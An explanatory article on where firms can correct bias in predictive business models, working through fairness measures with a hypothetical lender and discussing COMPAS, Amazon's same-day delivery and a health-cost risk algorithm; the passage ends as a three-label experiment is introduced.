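# Where to correct bias in business analytics: problem formulation, data collection, algorithm modification or post-processing

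## How bias enters an analytics project and how it is measured

Business analytics is the use of data and models to inform or make a firm's decisions, such as whom to lend to, whom to interview, what price to quote and where to offer fast delivery. Many of these decisions rest on a predictive model, a formula that a computer fits to past records and uses to estimate something not yet known about new cases. The decisions can be worse for some groups than for others even if nobody intended it. For instance, the American retailer Staples adjusted its online prices based on how close a customer lived to a competitor's store. Poorer customers often lived farther away, so they faced higher prices.

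Firms worry most about such gaps when they follow a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age by which the law or the firm forbids treating people differently without justification. A firm that finds such a gap must decide where in the project to correct it. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) list four points where managers can intervene: the formulation of the problem, the data, the algorithm, and the output of the finished model. They argue that no single one is best, because what works depends heavily on where the bias came from.

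### From business goal to decision

A lender that wants to make profitable loans must first turn that goal into a prediction task, because no model can predict "a good customer". The lender chooses a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, such as "loan repaid". It also decides whether the model should sort applicants into classes or estimate a quantity such as the expected loss. This step is called **problem formulation**. The label is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In an example from De-Arteaga and colleagues, an employer looking for the most qualified candidates may predict future performance reviews or sales instead. If the proxy tracks the real goal less well for one group, bias enters the project before anyone works with the data.

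Next the lender assembles its records of past borrowers, including what it knew about them and how their loans turned out. These borrowers may differ from future applicants. A variable may predict outcomes well for one group and poorly for another, and the recorded outcomes may contain errors. As a remedy, **data collection** means obtaining new records, new variables or better labels.

Next, during training, the software searches for the formula with the smallest average error over all the records. If one group supplies four-fifths of the records, its patterns largely determine the formula, and the model may fit the smaller group badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the sample mirrors the population perfectly. **Algorithm modification** changes how the model learns from the data, through weights, constraints, penalties or the choice among several models.

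The trained model gives each applicant a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and a cut-off turns scores into approvals and refusals. **Post-processing** changes the scores, cut-offs or rankings without changing the model. If a loan officer can override the model and follows its recommendations more readily for one group than for another, decisions can be unequal even when the scores are unbiased.

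Computer scientists usually divide this sequence differently. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version, in which pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the predictions. Reweighting, which gives some training records more influence than others, is pre-processing in that scheme, but it counts as algorithm modification here because it adds no new information. The lender still has the same people, variables and outcomes, and only their influence on the formula changes. A manager who has budgeted for "fixing the data" should know whether that means collecting new data or reweighting existing records.

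The standard scheme also has no stage for choosing the label. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 341 studies of bias mitigation, which classified 212 publications as in-processing, 123 as pre-processing and 56 as post-processing. Research has therefore focused largely on what a firm can do after it has settled the prediction task, so the number of published methods is a poor guide to where a firm should start.

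### A lender with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender illustrates the measures. It receives 1,000 applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. A repaid loan earns it 100 and a default costs it 400, so a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. The example assumes that every outcome is known, including whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never observes.

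| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 640 | 120 |
| Would default | 160 | 80 |
| Approved | 600 | 90 |
| Approved and repay | 560 | 75 |
| Approved and default | 40 | 15 |
| Selection rate | 75% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 18.75% |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. *Statistical parity* requires equal selection rates across groups. The lender does not meet it, because group B's rate is 30 percentage points lower than group A's, a ratio of 0.60.

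Under a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a group. The lender's ratio of 0.60 would fail this "80 percent rule", though the rule applies to hiring and is only a yardstick for loans. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its official standing is weakening. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach conflicts with Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has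 since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the regulatory agenda gave an expected effective date of January 2027.

A firm that builds the rule into its software should check the formula. In a hiring example, De-Arteaga and colleagues write the rule as a cap of 0.8 on the absolute *difference* between two selection rates. This looks like a mistake, because the rule concerns a ratio. The lender's difference is 0.30, so the lender would pass the test as printed but fail the actual rule.

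Unlike the selection rate, the true positive rate depends on who would have repaid. It is the share of people with the good outcome whom the model selects. The lender approves 560 of the 640 good payers in group A and 75 of the 120 in group B, so it turns away one good payer in eight in group A and three in eight in group B. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, which is 40 of 160 in group A and 15 of 80 in group B. *Equalized odds* requires both rates to match across groups, and both differ here.

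The last row of the table shows the share of approved loans that are repaid, which is 93.3% in group A and 83.3% in group B. This share is the precision of the approvals, and *equal precision*, or predictive parity, requires it to be the same in both groups. Someone who looked only at this row could accuse the lender of being too lenient with group B, because approved borrowers in that group default two and a half times as often as those in group A. The true positive rates could instead be used to accuse the lender of being too harsh with group B.

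*Calibration* is a property of the scores before any cut-off is applied. It requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. For example, if applicants from group A with a score of 0.80 repay 80% of the time, applicants from group B with that score must also repay 80% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues define predictive parity as equal precision but then describe a model that satisfies it as calibrated across groups, treating the two properties as the same. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, distinguishes the two and points out that well-calibrated scores can fail equal precision at a given cut-off, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above it.

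The lender could be such a case. Suppose that approved applicants score either 0.95 or 0.80, and that both scores are accurate in both groups. If eight-ninths of approved applicants in group A and two-ninths in group B score 0.95, the repayment rates are 93.3% in group A and 83.3% in group B. Every gap in the table remains, even though the lender applied the same break-even cut-off to both groups. A manager can therefore conclude from a gap on one of these measures that the groups fare differently, but not why.

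### Why the measures conflict

It would be convenient if a good enough remedy could close all the gaps together. In general it cannot, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova ties the measures together in one equation. With *p* for the share of a group that would repay (the base rate), it reads, in the lender's terms:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

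The lender's figures satisfy the equation. For group A, 4 × 0.0714 × 0.875 gives 0.25; for group B, 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.625 gives 0.1875. The first factor is the odds of repayment in the group, which no model can change. If the lender raised group B's precision and true positive rate to group A's levels, group B's false positive rate would be 9.4%, against 25% in group A. When base rates differ, equalizing any two of precision, true positive rate and false positive rate makes the third differ between the groups.

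Statistical parity conflicts with equalized odds in a similar way. If both groups had a true positive rate of 87.5% and a false positive rate of 25%, the lender would approve 105 good payers and 20 defaulters in group B, or 125 of 200 applicants (62.5%). Group A's approval rate would stay at 75%. The 12.5-point gap comes from the difference in base rates and would disappear only if the model approved good payers and defaulters at the same rate.

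Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores, with no cut-off involved. They show that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: calibration within each group, the same average score for good payers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. In group A, calibration requires the scores to sum to the 640 expected repayments. If the good payers average 0.90, they account for 576 of that total, which leaves 64 for 160 defaulters, an average of 0.40. In group B, the good payers account for 108 of 120, which leaves 12 for 80 defaulters, an average of 0.15. Defaulters in group A therefore look far more creditworthy than defaulters in group B, even though the scores are calibrated and good payers average the same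 in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and that the result holds however the scores are produced, whether by software or by a human judge.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found support for both statements. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in these data reoffended, high-risk ratings with equal precision for both groups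 had to have different error rates.

The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap at once, but a firm can still narrow several together if its predictions improve. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that pursuing one measure will necessarily increase the disparity on the others. In the version of the lender with equalized odds, group B has 105 good payers and 20 defaulters among its approvals. Compared with the starting point, the gap in selection rates has shrunk from 30 points to 12.5, enough to pass the 80 percent rule, and the gap in precision has shrunk from 10 points to 9.3. Several measures improved together because the lender now tells good payers from bad ones better in group B. A firm that can only move the cut-off on its existing score is more constrained, because approving more applicants in group B will usually mean approving riskier ones,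 which lowers precision there.

### Choosing a measure before a remedy

A manager therefore has to choose which gap matters before anyone can judge whether a remedy has worked. For the lender, the measures even imply corrections in opposite directions. Statistical parity requires 60 more approvals in group B, and at least 15 of those loans would default because only 45 good payers remain among the refused applicants. Equal true positive rates require approving 30 more good payers. Equal precision requires approving about ten fewer of the 15 defaulters in group B, and the quickest way to do that is to raise the approval threshold and lend to fewer people in the group that already gets fewer loans.

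De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that managers ask what good or burden the decision distributes, which past injustice it might compound, and what else the score will be used for. For a lender, the good is credit and the injustice is past exclusion from it. This is a reason to track the good payers whom the lender turns away, and therefore the true positive rate. (De-Arteaga and colleagues refer to false positives here because they assume a model that predicts default.) But a default can hurt the borrower as well as the lender, so there is also reason to track the false positive rate. If a loan officer uses the scores to make the final decision, calibration is hard to give up, because without it the officer would have good reason to interpret the same score differently for the two groups.

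A practical advantage of statistical parity is that it can be calculated without outcome data. All the other measures rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. If the lender's files wrongly listed some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, the 60% base rate would be too low, and the true positive rate and precision calculated from those files would also be wrong.

These measures all compare groups. Other definitions compare individuals and require similar people to get similar results. They are harder to apply because someone has to define "similar", and they can conflict with the group measures. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the example of using separate cut-offs for two groups to equalize selection rates, which means that nearly identical applicants from different groups can get different decisions.

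### Deleting the protected attribute

Removing race or sex from the data does not guarantee that a model won't discriminate, though many firms would rather do this than face the whole choice. Amazon's same-day delivery is the standard example. In 2016 Bloomberg reporters compared the ZIP codes where Amazon offered the service with census data on race. Chicagoist's *You Can't Use Amazon Prime's Same-Day Service On Most Of The South Side* (2016) reports that 98% of white residents and 54% of Black residents in Chicago had access. Treated as selection rates, those figures give a ratio of 0.55, a little worse than the invented lender's. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) reports that the predominantly Black neighbourhood of Roxbury was the only part of metropolitan Boston without the service.

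Amazon said that it had not used race, and the reporters found no evidence that it had. It named three criteria: the concentration of subscribers to its paid Prime programme in each area, the distance to a warehouse, and the availability of delivery partners. All three depend on location, so where Black and white residents live in different areas, the criteria also sort people by race to some extent, whether or not race appears in the data. It remains unclear which criterion mattered most because, according to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016), Amazon declined to give Bloomberg figures on where its members and warehouses were.

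De-Arteaga and colleagues treat Amazon's same-day delivery service as a case in which the company estimated customer volume accurately but the outcome was still objectionable. Amazon eventually changed the decision itself, promising the service to every ZIP code in the 27 cities where it was available (Vanian, 2016, *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas*). In December 2024, the District of Columbia sued the company, alleging that it had secretly ended its fastest deliveries to two predominantly Black ZIP codes while still charging residents the full Prime fee (Hadero, 2024, *Lawsuit*).

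Deleting a sensitive variable can also make predictions worse for the group the deletion is supposed to protect. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of first-generation college graduates, who may leave with lower grades than classmates of the same ability because they had less support. A hiring model that includes first-generation status can learn that a given grade indicates greater ability in these graduates. Without that variable, the model treats all grades alike and underrates first-generation graduates. But including the variable can also harm them. If they have struggled in their first jobs for reasons outside their control, the model may learn to score them lower than other candidates with otherwise identical profiles.

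Removing the attribute sometimes helps a little. In research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues on predicting people's occupations from online biographies, removing explicit indicators of gender narrowed the gap between women and men, but did not close it, without lowering overall accuracy. Deletion is therefore worth testing, but measuring the results by group requires the attribute that the firm has deleted. For example, a lender with no record of who belongs to group B could not fill in any row of the table above. Knight Lab recounts that one of the Bloomberg journalists first noticed the gap in Amazon's map from knowing the neighbourhoods' demographics, and that the team then used census data on race to measure it.

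## Finding where the bias comes from

The lender turns away three in eight good payers in group B and one in eight in group A. It may have too few records of people in group B, its variables may contain little information about them, or its files may list some of their repaid loans as defaults. Each problem needs a different correction. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish six sources of bias and suggest remedies for each.

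### Six sources of bias

*Sampling bias* is a mismatch between the people in the data and the people the firm applies the model to. For example, a retailer creates it by fitting a marketing model to customers in one region and using it nationwide.

*Differential subgroup validity* means that a variable predicts the outcome better for one group than for another. If a health-management company asks customers whether they have a red rash, the answers are informative only for some skin colours. A variable can also become less informative once people know it counts. Applicants who can afford tutoring and repeat attempts raise their scores on an admissions test, so a given score no longer means the same thing for richer and poorer applicants.

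*Label bias* occurs when the error in recorded outcomes differs between groups. A model trained on managers' past reviews of employees will reproduce the managers' prejudices along with their judgement.

*An objective that minimises average error* lets the larger group's patterns dominate the model, partly because analysts usually limit a model's complexity to avoid fitting noise in the data. The lender's model may then fit only one relationship between income and repayment, and that relationship will mostly be group A's.

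*Assumptions built into the task* can make the whole project unsound. Some firms sell software that infers personality traits from facial photographs, and employers might use it to screen applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this with physiognomy, the debunked theory that appearance reveals character.

*Uneven use by staff* arises after scoring, as when loan officers override the model more often for one group.

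| Source | Remedy that De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend | Their warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Change how the firm collects data. Fairness constraints or post-processing may help if the data contain enough information about the under-sampled group. | Collect data ethically and with informed consent. |
| Differential subgroup validity | Modify the algorithm so that it captures differences between groups. | Using different patterns for different groups may conflict with some regulation. |
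| Label bias | Revisit the problem formulation, or collect a less biased outcome. | Constraints and post-processing may mislead, because most of them treat the recorded outcome as true. |
| An objective that serves the average | Modify the algorithm. | Relying too heavily on the chosen performance measure can hide the problem. |
| Assumptions built into the task | Revisit the problem formulation. | The right answer may be not to build the system. |
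| Uneven use by staff | Modify the algorithm if this helps people and model work together, and monitor decisions after launch. | Studying the model alone will not reveal the problem. |

De-Arteaga and colleagues based this table on their reading of the literature, not on an experiment comparing the remedies, and they hedge most entries with "may" or "likely". For differential subgroup validity, the recommended change to the algorithm helps only if the data contain something that predicts the outcome in the disadvantaged group. If the only symptom on file is a red rash, no algorithm can recover symptoms the company never asked about. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their article that collecting additional variables can help in such a case.

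### Tests that tell the sources apart

Before looking for a cause, the lender should check that the gap is not an accident of small numbers. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a proposed procedure for auditing medical risk models, calculate the smallest gap in true positive rates that a sample can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group, and *p* is a reference rate, set at 0.30. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Group B has 120 good payers, so the lender can detect gaps of about 17 points or more, including the actual gap of 25 points. If the lender then looked at a part of group B with only 30 good payers, the threshold would rise to 33 points, and finding no significant gap there would be very weak evidence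 that none exists.

The label is the best place to start the diagnosis, because most of the other tests treat it as correct. An analyst can test the label by comparing it with a second measure of the same goal, separately for each group. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, suggest asking whether the label records a plainly different event from the one that matters, such as arrests instead of convictions, and whether alternative labels agree with one another. Researchers compared patients' costs with their chronic conditions in this way to expose racial bias in an algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for health need. The lender could check the loans marked as defaults against bank records. If a quarter of group B's recorded defaults turned out to be repaid loans, and almost none of group A's did, the label would be biased.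 The second measure must have an independent origin, because a credit bureau's file that merely copies the lender's own reports would match them even where they are wrong.

To look for sampling bias, the lender can compare the people in its data with the people who apply. Groups can drop out of a dataset for mundane reasons. Black and colleagues point out that matching records by surname can lose women who changed their names when they married, and that software that discards special characters can exclude people whose names have accents.

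Counting the people in each group is only a first step, however, because a small group does not always get worse predictions. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%.

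The reason people are missing from the data also matters. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model still works for the whole population if selection into the data depended only on variables the model uses. If past loan officers favoured high incomes, and the model includes income, the shortage of poorer borrowers need not distort its predictions, as long as there are enough of them to learn from. If officers instead relied on an unrecorded impression of who would repay, selection depended partly on repayment, the outcome being predicted, and the model's estimates can be wrong for new applicants.

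A third test is to train the model on larger and larger portions of the data and plot the error for each group. If the curves are still falling and converging, more records should help. Chen and colleagues did this with census data on 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between women and men in false negative rates (the share of high earners whom the model missed) shrank by 40%. From the fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already 7.8 points with the data they had (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women), so more records of the same kind would do almost nothing to narrow it. These estimates are rough because, at practical sample sizes, the error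 that more data would remove is usually larger than the error that would remain, which makes the remainder hard to estimate.

The lender can also fit a separate model for each group. If group B's own model predicts its repayments better than the joint model does, the two groups probably follow different patterns, and the joint model has learned mostly group A's. If it predicts them worse, the patterns may still differ, because each separate model has fewer records to learn from. Errors rose in both groups for this reason when Chen and colleagues tried separate models. Alternatively, the lender can keep one model and add group membership as a variable. Pfohl and colleagues compared models with and without race and ethnicity on American census survey data. Including them improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but made little difference to predictions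 of income. This test can also miss a difference between groups, because adding membership changes nothing if postcode and other variables already reveal who belongs to group B.

None of these tests can detect whether staff use the model differently for different groups. To detect this, the lender has to compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions and calculate the override rate for each group. There is no statistical test for assumptions built into the task, so someone has to ask whether what the model predicts can be inferred from the inputs.

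### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues provide a theory of why some gaps shrink with more data and others do not. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and split each group's expected error into three parts. *Noise* is the error that remains even for the best possible prediction from the available variables. *Bias*, in a narrower statistical sense than elsewhere in this subject, is the error that arises when the models' typical prediction differs from the best possible one. *Variance* is the error that arises because models trained on different samples disagree with one another. With *N*, *B* and *V* for the three parts, and 0 and 1 for the two groups:

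error in group *a* = *N*ₐ + *B*ₐ + *V*ₐ

gap = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

Suppose 70% of applicants with a particular profile repay, and both kinds of mistake count equally. The best prediction is "will repay", which is wrong 30% of the time. If the lender trained 100 models on different samples and 80 predicted repayment, the expected error would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%, or 38%. For yes-or-no outcomes, the typical prediction is the majority vote, which here is also the best prediction, so bias is zero. Variance contributes 20 points, the share of models that predicted default. Noise contributes the other 18 points, because in the yes-or-no case the formula multiplies the 30% by a weight, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, to account for models that differ from the best prediction but are right by chance.

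More records would make the models' predictions agree, and the error would fall towards 30%. Reducing it further requires another variable. Suppose that length of employment splits these applicants into two equal halves, of whom 95% and 45% repay. The best predictions are now wrong for 5% of one half and 45% of the other, an average of 25%. If a simple formula labelled this profile "will default" in every sample, the error would be 70%, and more records would not correct it. A richer model can reduce this bias, but it can also fit chance patterns in the data, which can increase variance in a small group.

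The differences in the second formula can be positive or negative, so they can offset each other. In the census data, one method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. If a model had higher variance for women, that would partly hide the difference in noise. More records could then make the model more accurate for both sexes but still widen the gap in total error.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap in expected error without new information or additional bias or variance. A fairness constraint provides no new information, so it can close such a gap only by adding error. They argue that this is justified only when the model is already close to the best possible one and the firm cannot measure any further variables. To decide which variables to look for, they identified types of people with unusually large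 gaps. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, while in other occupations it missed 54% and 46%. They suggest that finer categories of managerial job might reduce the gap.

A firm can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise is much harder to estimate, because no method is guaranteed to approach the right answer without assumptions about the data. However, the noise cancels out when a firm compares two models on the same data, so the firm can still tell whether a richer model has reduced the bias.

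The decomposition also assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels. If staff randomly marked some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, the errors would look like noise, and the lender might pay for new variables when it should be correcting its files.

### How later work changed the analysis

*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) applies the same decomposition to models trained on data where only some records have labels, and *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies it to image classifiers. Other researchers have found problems with the decomposition.

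Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, argue that variance matters more than most fairness research assumes. They trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. For about half of the defendants, two models picked at random agreed less than 70% of the time, and for nearly a quarter they agreed only about half the time, no better than chance. On most of the standard benchmark datasets, predictions were close to fair once the researchers accounted for this arbitrariness, even without a fairness remedy. A lender that measures a gap in a single trained model should therefore retrain it on resampled data before trying to correct the gap. Even if the retrained models agree, they may not be accurate, since they can all make the same mistake.

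Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement directly, without the decomposition. The related *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that the typical prediction is a majority vote when all errors are weighted equally, but becomes much more complicated when they are not. This affects most business uses. A default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, so an analysis that weights both errors equally addresses a slightly different problem from the lender's.

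Pfohl and colleagues challenge the assumption that a gap needs correcting. Even the best possible model, fitted to plentiful and representative data, will usually have different error rates for different groups, because the groups differ in their circumstances. They propose reweighting the whole population to resemble one group, for example in income and debts, and then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. If the gap disappears, differences in the applicants' circumstances explain it. The method can mislead when the model fits badly, because it cannot separate errors due to too little data from errors that no model could avoid. They leave that problem to future work, so it is still useful to plot how errors change as the amount of data grows.

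Newer methods divide the gap differently. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and He, 2023) separates discrimination inherent in the data from discrimination caused by modeling choices. Wang and colleagues found that leading remedies work well against the second kind on standard datasets, but that much room for improvement remains when data have missing values. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a method that searches for groups with unusual errors. The firm does not have to name the groups in advance, and the method can find an age cut-off, for example. It also distinguishes predictions that are consistently too high or too low from those that are erratic. Erratic predictions can result from noise as well as from variance in Chen and colleagues' sense, so a manager could not tell from this result alone whether to buy more records or more variables.

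### Mixed causes and hidden causes

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that several sources of bias can be present at once. They often arise from the same past decisions. A lender that used to refuse most applicants from group B will have few records of them, which gives the group little weight in the average error that the model minimises. The lender may also have chosen its variables because they worked for group A. Correcting only one source can then backfire. Black and colleagues cite research in which selectively gathering more records to address sampling bias made models more unfair when the labels were also biased.

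Some causes leave identical traces in the data. Suppose 140 of the 200 applicants in group B would repay, but the lender's files wrongly show 20 of them as defaulters. The files would look the same if those 20 people had really defaulted, so no analysis of the files alone can distinguish the two cases. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a formula for the amount of label bias, but only by assuming that an unseen, unbiased label exists and that whoever recorded the outcomes was otherwise trying to be accurate. Pfohl and colleagues similarly conclude that a firm cannot detect biased selection or measurement in its data without knowing something about how the bias arose.

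That knowledge has to come from people who understand the business. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) recommends that a domain expert draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each path from group membership to the outcome as fair or unfair. According to the primer, common approaches to fairness are often incompatible because they make different unstated assumptions about the bias. A diagram makes the assumptions visible, although it can be wrong.

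Software designed to identify the cause of bias automatically requires the same knowledge. Roy and colleagues tested one such diagnostic on synthetic patients, planting either a misleading variable or mislabelled outcomes as the cause. It classified all 144 cases correctly, including those with no planted problem. When they planted both causes together, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 cases and to the labels in 27, because it could return only one answer. When they had it examine the wrong variables, it missed the true cause in all 48 cases and reported no material problem in 36 of them. The 144 correct results also relied on a matched set of patients without the planted disparity, and lenders have no equivalent data for their customers.

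### Can people make the diagnosis?

Black and colleagues tested how well people with technical training trace harms to their causes. The participants were 37 students in a graduate course on the ethics of machine learning, and all had already taken at least one machine-learning class. After a 45-minute lecture on how bias enters at each stage, the students formed teams and chose a field such as lending or child welfare. The teams had 30 minutes to describe a prediction task, a harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

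Many teams struggled at every step. The finance team blamed lending disparities on "biases of developers". The child welfare team blamed harm to Black communities on software that recorded race in only three categories, but didn't plausibly explain how this would raise those communities' risk scores. It also proposed choosing training records at random. Several teams blamed "biased data" and recommended more comprehensive data, a recommendation too vague to act on.

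The study is small and has no comparison group, and Black and colleagues report themes instead of counting correct answers, so it cannot show how often firms misdiagnose bias or whether experienced analysts would do better. The students also had no dataset, so they could not run any of the tests described above. Still, the exercise suggests that a lecture and a list of sources are not enough, even for people who chose to take a course on the subject. Better tools are also scarce. Black and colleagues found roughly 300 papers on bias at particular stages of a project, and only 17% of them offered a way to measure whether a given choice would cause unfairness.

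## Changing what the model is asked to predict

When a firm traces bias to the label, or to an assumption built into the prediction task, it has to reformulate the task. Sometimes it can do this without collecting new data. Formulation involves several choices, and each can widen or narrow a gap between groups while the data stay the same.

### The choices inside a prediction task

Formulation starts with a *goal*. A hospital may offer some patients extra nursing care to cut spending or to keep its sickest patients well. The goal determines the *construct*, the abstract quantity the model should estimate, such as future spending or health need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) points out that hospitals really want to find the patients who would benefit most from the care. That is a causal question, because it depends on how the same patient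 would fare with and without the care. Hospitals therefore assume that the neediest patients benefit most, and try to predict need.

A database doesn't record a construct directly, so the firm needs a *label* to stand for it. The lender could label a loan as bad after one missed payment, or only if the borrower never repays. Suppose that people in group B have irregular wages and often pay late, but repay in full as often as people in group A with similar finances. Only the first label would lower group B's scores, though both labels come from the same files.

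The *unit* is whatever receives a score, such as a person, a household or a neighbourhood. When Amazon extended same-day delivery from selected ZIP codes to whole cities, it in effect made the city the unit, which would remove any gap between neighbourhoods in the same city.

The firm also chooses between *classification* and *regression*. A classifier estimates how likely something is, and a regression model estimates how much of it to expect. Consider a tax authority with two invented taxpayers:

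| | Taxpayer 1 | Taxpayer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having underpaid | 90% | 30% |
| Amount owed if so | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected amount | $450 | $6,000 |
| Cost of an audit | $23 | $370 |
| Expected amount per dollar of cost | $19.60 | $16.20 |

Taxpayer 1 ranks first by probability, but taxpayer 2 ranks first by expected amount. If taxpayer 1 has a low income and taxpayer 2 a high one, the choice of ranking determines whether the low-income or the high-income taxpayer is audited.

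Finally, the firm sets a *capacity limit*, because it can rarely act on every case. If the authority can carry out a fixed number of audits, it raises more by auditing people like taxpayer 2, but if it has a fixed budget and plenty of taxpayers of both kinds, it raises more by auditing people like taxpayer 1, and the order reverses again.

The size of the limit also affects the ratio of selection rates. Suppose, as before, that the lender's 690 approved applicants score either 0.95 or 0.80, and that it can now fund only about 553 loans. It funds everyone who scores 0.95, which is about 533 people in group A and 20 in group B. Group A's selection rate drops from 75% to 67%, and group B's drops from 45% to 10%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's drops from 0.60 to 0.15, although nobody's score has changed.

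### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk-scoring tools to pick patients for care management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of the largest. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later health.

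Their main sample came from a large academic hospital and consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured and followed between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

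The researchers tested calibration. With *R* for the score and *Y* for an outcome, they asked whether

average *Y* among Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* among white patients with score *R*

Whether the model looked biased depended on the choice of *Y*. When *Y* was cost, Black and white patients with similar scores had nearly the same outcomes. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the model only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

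Black patients were much less healthy than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier long-term research, the difference in diabetes severity alone implied 30% higher mortality.

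The two results are consistent because Black patients generated less spending than equally sick white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues still found a difference of $1,144 when they compared patients with the same specific illnesses. A simple comparison of averages would have hidden this, because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending at a given level of illness, including difficulty keeping appointments because of transport, jobs and child care, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Better prediction would not have solved the problem, because even a perfect forecast of spending would rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient who received more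 care.

The researchers estimated how many people this affected by simulating changes to the commercial algorithm's ranking. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Black patients' share of those above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, so it measures the size of the problem and does not predict what a new model would achieve.

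### Three labels for the same patients

In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They then looked at the top 3% of scores among the remaining patients.

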